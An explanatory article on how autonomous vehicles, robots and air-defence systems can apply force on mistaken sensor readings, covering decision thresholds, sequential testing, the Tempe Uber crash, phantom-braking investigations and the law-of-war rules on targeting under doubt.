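# Safeguards against robots and autonomous weapons using force on mistaken perceptions

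## How a machine turns sensor readings into force, and where errors enter

Self-driving cars, industrial and household robots, and air defence missiles all apply force based on sensor readings. Sometimes those readings are wrong, and the machine brakes for no reason, crushes the object in its gripper, drives into somebody or fires at a friendly aircraft. The safeguards against such mistakes are technical checks, operating rules and human procedures that apply before a machine acts on a doubtful reading. They range from a threshold in braking software to the law of war, and all of them must address what a machine should do when the evidence is weak and the action can't be undone.

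The problem is older than current AI. In 1984 the US Army fielded the Patriot missile system, which has an automatic firing mode. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) counts it among the first tactical American weapons that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight. Investigators have since documented several failures in unusual detail. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 in 2003. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet.

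### From reading to motion

Most of these machines process sensor data in stages, and each stage passes a shorter description to the next. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical stages for cars as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. For example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and a pedestrian is 45 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left of its path, walking towards that path at 1.4 metres per second. The car will cover the 45 metres in three seconds, by which time the pedestrian will have walked 4.2 metres and will be in front of it.

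First, detection software reduces the readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) to a short list of objects, each with a position and a size. The software omits anything below its detection threshold, and later stages cannot plan around an object that is not on the list.

A single detection doesn't show how fast an object is moving, so tracking software links successive detections of the object and computes its heading and speed from the change in position, which takes time. If each position can be off by 10 centimetres, a speed computed from two readings a tenth of a second apart can be wrong by 2 metres per second, which is more than a person's walking speed. With readings a full second apart, the possible error falls to 0.2 metres per second. The tracker passes on the position and velocity and discards the individual readings. Tracking can also fail when detections are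 interrupted. *ADPerf* (2025), a study of delays in driving software, traced one failure to dropped sensor frames. The tracker treated an obstacle as gone after more than a second without a detection, and when the obstacle reappeared, the tracker had no past positions for it, so the software predicted its path poorly.

Classification attaches a label to each detected object. The Tempe car's software had four labels (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other"), according to the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. A classifier typically computes a score for every label. Suppose the person on foot scores 0.48 as a bicyclist, 0.45 as a pedestrian and 0.07 as "other". If the classifier passes on only the highest-scoring label, the next stage receives "bicyclist" with no indication that "pedestrian" scored almost as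 high.

Prediction turns the label and the track into a likely path over the next few seconds. The label matters because the software assigns typical goals to each class. In the Tempe car, the software generally assigned an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It also ignored an object's past positions whenever its label changed, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. If the software gave the person 4 metres from the car's path a velocity of zero, it would predict that they would stay 4 metres away, and the car would not slow down for them.

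A good deal of uncertainty can also be lost here. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) considers three sources of uncertainty: the other road user's intention, the car's own position, and the forecast path, whose spread grows further ahead. Neglecting any one of them made collision avoidance worse, so the design passes all three to the planner as explicit numbers. Ordinary interfaces often carry less information. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) describes them as passing on a few selected descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration.

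Planning chooses the car's own motion. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides it into planning a path to the destination, choosing a behaviour and working out the motion itself. A planner uses only some of what the earlier stages produce. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists the inputs that matter to it, including whether an obstacle exists, its position and class, its future path, the lanes and signals, and the car's own position. An upstream error that changes none of these inputs does not change the driving. The software can therefore get the colour of the person's coat wrong without consequence, but an error of two metres in the person's sideways position can change what the car does.

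The control stage converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A command to decelerate at 3 metres per second squared, for example, does not indicate whether a pedestrian, a plastic bag or a stray radar echo triggered it.

A missile battery goes through similar steps. In Hawley's account of Patriot, the radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew adds outside information. The rules of engagement, a military's orders on when and against whom its forces may use force, then determine whether the object is a valid target. Finally, a person authorises the launch or, in automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

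Errors pass down such a chain at once, but in a moving car they often fade as new readings arrive. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models this with a decaying exponential. An upstream error at time *s* raises the rate of downstream errors at a later time *t* by α·exp(−β(*t* − *s*)), where α is the size of the immediate effect and β is the rate at which new data override it. If β were 2 per second, half the effect would be gone after about a third of a second and 86% after one second. The machine could still do harm if it took drastic action before the error faded.

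### Kinds of misperception

A misperception is any gap between what the machine takes to be there and what is there. It can take several forms:

- A missed object is there, but the machine has no record of it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, describes how the Cruise robotaxi lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just struck.
- An invented object exists only in the machine's record. Before the loss of the F-18, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that Hawley puts down to electromagnetic interference.
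- With a wrong label, the object is real but the machine takes it for something else. The Tornado became an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, as the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament.
- A wrong predicted path puts the object in the wrong place a few seconds from now. For part of the approach in Tempe, the software predicted that a woman crossing the road would travel along the neighbouring lane.
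- Stale data were right once. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes Navy investigators on "stale IFF video", meaning out-of-date returns from identification friend or foe, the radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.
- A machine can also have a wrong estimate of its own state. The Cruise car registered its collision as a side impact and began to pull over with the pedestrian underneath.

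A false alarm is a report of a threat or obstacle that is not there, and a miss is a failure to report one that is. A wrong label can cause either error. If the system labels a jet as a missile, that is a false alarm, and if it labels a missile as an airliner, that is a miss. Stale data is a particular problem for weapons, because the data can go out of date after the decision to fire. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists a change after launch in the context that justified lethal force as one cause of failure.

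### Anomaly and error

An anomaly is an unusual input, while an error is a wrong output. They are easy to confuse because unusual inputs cause many errors, but either can occur without the other. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume is an anomaly, but if the car labels the figure a pedestrian and brakes, there is no error. A detector can also miss a grey van on an ordinary street at dusk, which is an error without an anomaly.

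An experiment in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference between unusual inputs and misclassified ones. The researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and brightened them in steps. Their network correctly labelled 93.7% of the unaltered pictures and 37.9% of the most heavily brightened ones. Given 1,000 pictures of each kind, a check that accepted every unaltered picture and rejected every heavily brightened one would let through about 63 errors, such as a frog labelled a ship, and discard about 379 correct answers, such as a cat labelled a cat. It is also unclear where "unusual" begins, because accuracy was still 80.4% at the mildest brightening.

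Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs *x* on which it is right, meaning that *f(x)* = Ω(*x*), where Ω(*x*) is the true answer. Each model has its own scope, so two networks trained on the same pictures will probably have different scopes.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three boundaries: the operating conditions for which engineers designed the system, the range of its training data, and the model's scope, meaning the inputs it handles correctly. Its example is software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Fog would be outside the operating conditions if the designers had ruled it out. A permitted airport with markings unlike any in the training images would be outside the training data. If the software marks a familiar runway in the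 wrong part of the image in clear weather, that image is outside the model's scope but inside the other two boundaries.

A confident output does not prove that the model has interpreted an image correctly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid and produce a confident answer even though the model's internal representation lacks the features it normally relies on.

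### Irreversible action, and irreversible inaction

An irreversible action is a physical act whose harm nobody can undo once the act has begun or is complete. How irreversible an action is depends largely on how long it can still be cancelled, compared with how long it takes to notice the mistake.

Braking hard for a phantom obstacle is nearly reversible. The software can release the brake as soon as the phantom disappears, and the harm is slight unless a car behind has already hit the vehicle. A robot hand can also reopen, which is enough if it gripped a cardboard box but not if it broke a finger. A collision does its damage within a fraction of a second. Hawley notes that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, so even after a launch there is time to intervene, but that time is short and people may not use it. USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets within about a minute, and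 according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

Doing nothing can cause harm as irreversible as acting. The car in the example above, braking at 7 metres per second squared (the limit that Uber had set for automatic braking in the Tempe car), needs 16 metres to stop. Once a person in its path is closer than that, a little over a second away, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. Braking that starts at 10 metres still cuts the impact speed from 54 to 33 km/h, so the harm depends on how long the car waits. The stakes are higher for a ship. Fortune (2024) reported that incoming fire from the Houthi forces in Yemen had at times left sailors just seconds to decide. Holding fire saves the crew if the target is a friendly jet, but the ship may be lost if it is a cruise missile.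 "When in doubt, do nothing" therefore fails as a general rule, because the cautious choice depends on whether a false alarm or a miss would do the less reversible harm.

### Models that merge the stages

The staged chain lets engineers put a check at every hand-over. They can compare lidar and camera data before passing the label on, or test a predicted path before the planner uses it. Newer designs have fewer hand-overs. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which in 2024 replaced the whole stack, from camera input to vehicle actuation, with a single neural network.

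The equivalent in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. Examples include RT-2, OpenVLA, the π series and Gemini Robotics (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*). In the usual design, described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a visual encoder turns the image into numerical features, a language model combines them with an instruction such as "pick up the red block", and an action decoder produces the motor commands. Most of these models learn by imitation, which means training raises the probability of the movement a human demonstrator made in the same situation.

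Merging the stages can help because each hand-over in the staged chain loses information, while a network trained as a whole can, in principle, keep whatever serves the task. The merged network may internally represent something like "person, 4 metres to the left, walking", but no stage outputs this in a form that a separate check could read. Many of these models also issue a series of future movements from a single observation, as Li and colleagues explain, which makes motion smoother. If a robot carries out 50 movements at 50 per second before it takes a new image, the last movement is based on an image about a second old.

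Models trained by imitation have another limitation. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) points out that they have no representation of what their actions will cause and no mechanism to abstain, or decline to act, when the evidence is too weak. Simulator tests support this concern. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scored robot models on both whether they finished a task and how they carried it out, counting faults such as excessive contact and disturbed bystander objects. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), changes to the visual scene and its structure reduced safety far more than ordinary changes of wording did, which suggests that perception is a weaker point than understanding the instruction.

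One response is to train safe behaviour into the model. Kim and colleagues agree that this improves typical behaviour, but object that when the training fails on something new, nothing outside the model can stop the movement. They want separate checks, including an action gate, which sits between a decision and the motor, brake or weapon and can block, delay or reduce the action. That seems right for irreversible force, though a motor command alone gives the gate little evidence of whether the model misread the scene. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, works around this by monitoring the robot's behaviour for signs of impending failure, such as planned movements that are inconsistent from one moment to the next or a lack of progress on the task.

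## How sure a machine should be, and when it should wait

The designers of an action gate must decide how strong the evidence has to be before the gate allows an action. Decision theory gives a short rule for a machine that must choose now whether to act, but the rule changes when the machine can wait for another reading.

### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that the threat or obstacle is real. The machine can go wrong by acting when nothing is there, which does harm *W*, or by failing to act when something is, which does harm *M*. Acting therefore has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and not acting has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

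*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

How sure a machine should be before it acts depends only on the ratio between the harm of acting on a false threat and the harm of ignoring a real one. If the two harms are equal, the machine should act when the threat is more likely real than not. If a wrongful shot is 50 times as bad as a missed threat, the probability that the threat is real must exceed 50/51, or about 98%. If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car should brake when the probability that a pedestrian is in its path exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

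*W* and *M* are each the extra harm compared with the right choice in the same situation, so *M* is smaller when acting might not prevent the harm. If an interceptor stops only 70% of real missiles, wrongly holding fire adds only 70% of the damage a missile does, on average, because the other 30% would get through anyway. The threshold for firing then rises from 98.0% to 98.6%. Similarly, if a car is so close to a pedestrian that braking would remove only a tenth of the harm, the ratio of *M* to *W* falls from 100 to 10 and the braking threshold rises from 1% to 9%.

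### Why a good sensor can still be wrong most of the time

The *p* in the rule isn't the accuracy of the sensor. It also depends on how common real threats are. Suppose that one radar track in 100 is hostile, and that the sensor flags 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 tracks:

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
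| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 293 flagged tracks, 95 are hostile, so a flagged track has about a 32% chance of being hostile. The chance is this low, even though the sensor rarely flags a harmless track, because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1.

At 32%, a weapon with a 98% threshold must hold fire. If it fired on all 293 flagged tracks, it would stop 95 real threats but make 198 wrongful shots, which count as much as 9,900 missed threats. The same numbers could describe a car, with "hostile" meaning that a pedestrian is about to step into its path. Braking for all 293 objects would mean 198 needless stops, while ignoring them would mean hitting 95 people, which counts as much as 9,500 needless stops. The car should therefore brake on the same evidence that is too weak for the weapon to fire. A correctly designed car may brake needlessly about twice as often as it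 brakes for a pedestrian who is about to step into its path.

The base rate can change quickly. The share of tracks that are hostile is probably higher around a ship under attack than around one on a quiet patrol. If half of all tracks were hostile, a flagged track would have a 97.9% chance of being hostile, still slightly below the threshold for firing.

### Can anyone know the costs?

Many people will object that these harms can't be compared, or that nobody knows how large they are. No measurement would settle how many jolted passengers equal one death.

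Any confidence threshold *t* for firing implies how much worse a wrongful shot is than a missed threat, even if nobody chose to compare the two. The ratio is *t* / (1 − *t*), so setting a battery to fire at 90% implies that a wrongful shot is nine times as bad as a missed threat, and setting it to 99.9% implies that it is 999 times as bad. Writing the ratio down at least lets other people dispute it.

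The decision also often doesn't depend on the exact ratio. At 32%, the choice changes only when *W* crosses about 0.48 times *M*. Braking is therefore right unless a needless stop does at least about half as much harm as hitting a pedestrian, and firing is wrong unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than about half as bad as letting a real threat through. People who disagree a good deal about these harms can still agree on both decisions. When the harms are uncertain, the rule can use their averages, provided the uncertainty is unrelated to whether the track is hostile. For example, if a wrongful shot is equally likely to be 10 or 90 times as bad as a missed threat, the rule gives the same 98% threshold as if it were known to be 50 times as bad.

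These replies don't fully answer the objection. The harm an error does varies with the situation, so a single fixed threshold will often be wrong. A hard stop, for example, is nearly harmless on an empty road but dangerous with a lorry close behind. Different errors also harm different people. A missed missile harms a ship's crew, while a wrongful shot harms the crew of a friendly aircraft, which is a reason for someone answerable for both to set the threshold. Some people also hold that no gain can justify killing an innocent person. This treats a wrongful killing as infinitely worse than a failure to fire and sets the threshold at 100%, so a weapon that followed it would never fire, because it could never be completely certain. Military law doesn't demand complete certainty, and it states its standards in words, which the next section discusses.

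### Waiting for another reading

A machine can often look again before deciding. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this efficiently. In his sequential test, the machine takes a reading and then accepts that the threat is real, dismisses it, or takes another reading.

For each reading, Wald's test divides the probability of that reading if the threat is real by its probability if the threat is not real, then multiplies a running product by the result. The test accepts the threat as real once the product reaches about (1 − β)/α and dismisses it once the product falls to about β/(1 − α), where α is the tolerable rate of false alarms and β the tolerable rate of misses. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent readings, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

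Combining the test with the threshold rule starts from the base rate, which in the example above gives odds of 1 to 99 that a track is hostile. Each flag multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, and each reading without a flag divides them by 19.6. One flag raises the probability to 32%, a second to 95.8% and a third to 99.9%, so the weapon needs three flags in a row to pass 98%. If the third reading has no flag, the probability drops to 54% and the weapon has to keep observing.

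This arithmetic assumes that errors in the readings are independent. Three readings of the same distorted echo, taken a tenth of a second apart, may repeat one mistake, in which case the true probability stays close to 32%. A different kind of sensor can help more than more readings from the same one, as discussed later.

Waiting has a further value when one of the choices is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed this in 1974 for development that permanently destroys a natural area. If better information is on the way, leaving the area alone is worth more than a comparison of today's average costs and benefits suggests, because it can still be developed later. Economists call the difference option value.

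The same reasoning applies to a missile. Suppose a track is hostile with a probability of 99%, which is above the 98% threshold, and count a missed threat as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful shot as 50:

- Firing now has an expected harm of 1% × 50, or 0.50.
- Never firing has an expected harm of 0.99.
- Taking one more independent reading, and firing only if it flags the track, has an expected harm of about 0.06. Of this, 0.01 comes from harmless tracks that the sensor flags and 0.05 from hostile ones that it doesn't.

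Firing now is better than never firing, but waiting is better than both unless the chance that a real missile becomes unstoppable during the wait is above about 47%. Crossing the threshold is therefore not enough to justify an irreversible action while there is still time to look again.

By contrast, the car gains nothing by waiting for another reading. At 32%, one clear reading would lower the probability only to 2.4%, which is still above the 1% threshold, so the car would brake whatever the next reading was. Braking also keeps options open, since the car can release the brake but can't undo a collision. The same argument from Arrow, Fisher and Henry that favours holding fire therefore favours slowing the car early.

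Waiting is no longer worthwhile when no sensor reading that could arrive in time would change the decision, or when waiting risks more harm than a better decision would avoid. As the deadline approaches, the thresholds for accepting and dismissing a threat should move closer to each other until they meet at the single threshold of the original rule.

A car's deadline for braking depends on its stopping distance. The car in the previous section is travelling at 54 km/h, 45 metres from the pedestrian, and needs 16 metres to stop, so it can keep observing for 1.9 seconds and still stop in time. If full braking starts a tenth of a second too late, the car hits the pedestrian at 16 km/h, and if it starts a full second too late, at 52 km/h, almost as fast as if it had not braked at all.

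### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car had a one-second hesitation built into it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe with an operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what followed:

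| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
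| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time the label changed, whereas Wald's sequential test works because every reading adds to the ones before it. The software therefore kept losing the evidence that mattered, her steady movement towards the car's lane. After more than four seconds of tracking, it again treated her as a stationary object.

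The software didn't need the right label to brake. A car should avoid hitting a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, so the relevant *p* is the probability that any of them will be in its path. With a threshold near 1%, a large object in the next lane whose label kept changing and whose path was uncertain was probably reason enough to slow down. By a calculation from the recorded speeds, the car could have started braking as late as about 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped in time, within Uber's own braking limits.

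At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres.

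The operator got no alert when the suppression began. She had been looking down towards a phone for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before impact. When the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software again checked whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. Braking could not prevent it, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but it struck the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

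The recorded speeds allow an estimate of how much the delay mattered. They put the car about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when suppression began, travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. If the car had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the square of its impact speed would have been 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3, which gives about 7.8 metres per second, or 17.5 mph. If braking had instead increased at the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The car would have reached her after 1.23 seconds, having slowed by only ½ × 5 × 1.23², or 3.8 metres per second.

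| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Energy compared with the actual crash |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph | 100% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 79% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph | 36% |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 17.5 mph | 20% |

Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have achieved little. The limit on how quickly braking could build up would have removed most of the benefit, and the rule against braking only to make a collision less severe would have prevented hard braking altogether. Police estimated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. If it had reached that rate instantly, it would have stopped about 1.5 metres short of her. But brakes take time to respond, and with a delay of even a tenth of a second, the car would have hit her at about 6 mph.

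Action suppression was a badly timed way to wait for better evidence. It began only in emergencies, when each tenth of a second mattered most, and it lasted a full second however little time remained. The software wasted the earlier seconds, when it could have watched at little risk, because it kept discarding what it had seen.

After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed and kept an object's past positions when its label changed, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash, the new software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. These results suggest the delay had been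 unnecessary, although they come from Uber and from tests at no more than 25 mph, initially on a one-mile loop.

### Phantom braking

Uber was right that false alarms can do harm. Other drivers ran into the back of its self-driving test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of those collisions followed needless braking.

False alarms are hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that one in a million of the objects a car passes is about to cause a collision, and that the car detects 95% of these and wrongly brakes for one harmless object in 100,000. It would brake unnecessarily about ten times for every real emergency. Drivers call this phantom braking, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated it in cars from several manufacturers.

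Its largest set of complaints concerned Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed a four-year investigation of 695,000 cars in June 2026, counted 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, or about 25,900 without duplicates. Typically, a car traveling at highway speed with nothing ahead of it lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA found no crashes. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it was not ruling out a defect.

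Those cases involved cruise control and driver-assistance functions, which slow a car moderately. The record is worse for automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard to prevent an imminent collision. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Honda's system in April 2024, it had received 1,294 complaints about Accord and CR-V cars, 31 of which alleged a crash. Including reports from Honda and other sources, the totals were 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Carrier Management (2024) put the totals at 2,876 complaints and about 3 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes a second investigation, which covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries.

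Honda argued that some customers might not have understood the system's limits, and in April 2026 a jury sided with the company in a class action over the braking, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. Three months later, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) offered new software for 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs because programming issues could cause unexpected deceleration.

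These figures give a rough idea of *W*. In the main Honda investigation there was about one crash for every 61 complaints. The true rate per needless activation is almost certainly lower, since a driver is more likely to report a crash than a brief jolt. Even if one needless activation in 61 caused a crash, and each crash was as bad as hitting a pedestrian, the braking threshold would be only 1.6%. The case for braking on weak evidence therefore still holds, at least when the car would otherwise hit a person.

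False alarms also do less direct harm, which complaint figures don't capture. A driver who tires of false alarms and switches the system off loses its protection in every later emergency. Engineers can also respond to false alarms by making the system slower to act, as Uber did.

### Testing for both errors

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, sets requirements for both failures to brake and false alarms. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the requirements for failures to brake. Cars must brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries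 a year.

4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists two track tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews use to cover holes and which can look like an obstacle to radar. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles. The car fails if its automatic system adds too much braking.

These tests can catch a system that reacts to two well-known sources of confusion, but they can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. Neither test reproduces the shadows on a sunny highway that many Tesla drivers described, and a fault that appears once in 10,000 miles will seldom show up in a few runs on a track. According to the original rule on govinfo, NHTSA considered requiring manufacturers to document their development process or store data on activations instead. Stored data would come closer to measuring the real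 rate of needless braking.

The rule's future is uncertain. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024, and carmakers soon asked for changes. That November the agency made small corrections in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) and refused the other requests. The head of the main industry group said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", and the group sued in January 2025. The court has put the case on hold.

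On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and said it endangers everyone on the road. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final.

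## What the law of war and rules of engagement require in cases of doubt

Diplomats wrote the law of war for human commanders, and they expressed the certainty it requires in words such as "doubt", "feasible" and "reasonable". Engineers would have to translate these words into a standard that an autonomous weapon can compute, and some of the words translate well.

### The treaty rules

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its articles deal with uncertainty:

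- Under article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Attackers may not target civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting.
- Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If it is doubtful whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.
- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

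States and courts read the first two rules less strictly than their literal wording, which would forbid almost every attack because some doubt nearly always remains. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that article 50(1) applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule doesn't override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. In the 2003 *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. In its commentary on the Protocol (ICRC, 1987), the International Committee of the Red Cross treats people of doubtful status as civilians until more information arrives.

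More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and most members of NATO. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either. These states must still follow customary law, which binds every state through general practice. The duties to verify targets and to call off mistaken attacks are widely accepted as customary law. The presumption of civilian status is more disputed, and the United States was for years its most prominent sceptic.

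The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, stated that customary law contained no presumption that people and objects are protected in cases of doubt. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* recounts that the Manual's drafters worried such a presumption would encourage fighters to hide among civilians and so endanger more civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time "indicates" that they are military objectives. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) describes another addition, a subsection on feasible precautions for verifying targets.

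The revised Manual is closer to the Protocol, but under the Protocol, doubt that remains at the end of the assessment protects the target, while the Manual's presumption is the starting point of a commander's good-faith assessment and can be displaced by information. It is unclear how much information that takes. In the radar example from the previous section, one flag from the sensor raised the probability that a track was hostile from 1% to 32%. The flag is information that points to a military target, yet the track is still about twice as likely to be harmless as hostile. Under the Protocol, that is plainly a case of doubt. A commander acting in good faith under the Manual should probably reach the same answer, but the Manual's word "indicates" doesn't settle the question. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes*, considered the revision significant but found that it left confusion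 about how to put it into practice.

### Rules of engagement

A military can use its rules of engagement (ROE) to forbid attacks that the law of war permits, but not to authorize unlawful ones. The standing American rules, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, allow force on two different grounds.

One ground for using force is the target's status. If the authorities have declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members whatever they are doing, provided they identify them correctly. The card that American ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003 defined this positive identification (PID) as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Soldiers without PID had to ask the next higher commander what to do.

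The other ground for using force is conduct. Units may always defend themselves against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) and against demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. A unit acting in self-defence needs to know that an attack is under way or imminent, but not who the attacker is.

Air defenders also work under a weapons control order, which a commander can change as the situation changes:

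| Order | When a crew may fire | An unidentified aircraft that poses no apparent threat |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order | Hold fire |
| Weapons tight | At aircraft recognised as hostile | Hold fire |
| Weapons free | At aircraft not recognised as friendly | May fire |

Weapons tight and weapons free set very different thresholds for firing. Suppose that every aircraft is either hostile or friendly, and that a crew counts an aircraft as "recognised" once it is 95% sure. Under weapons tight, the crew may fire once it is at least 95% sure that the aircraft is hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire unless it is at least 95% sure that the aircraft is friendly, so a 6% chance that the aircraft is hostile is enough. By the threshold rule, the tight order implies that a wrongful shot is 19 times as bad as a missed threat, and the free order implies the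 reverse. Switching from tight to free therefore changes the relative weight of the two errors by a factor of 361, even if the evidence about an aircraft stays the same.

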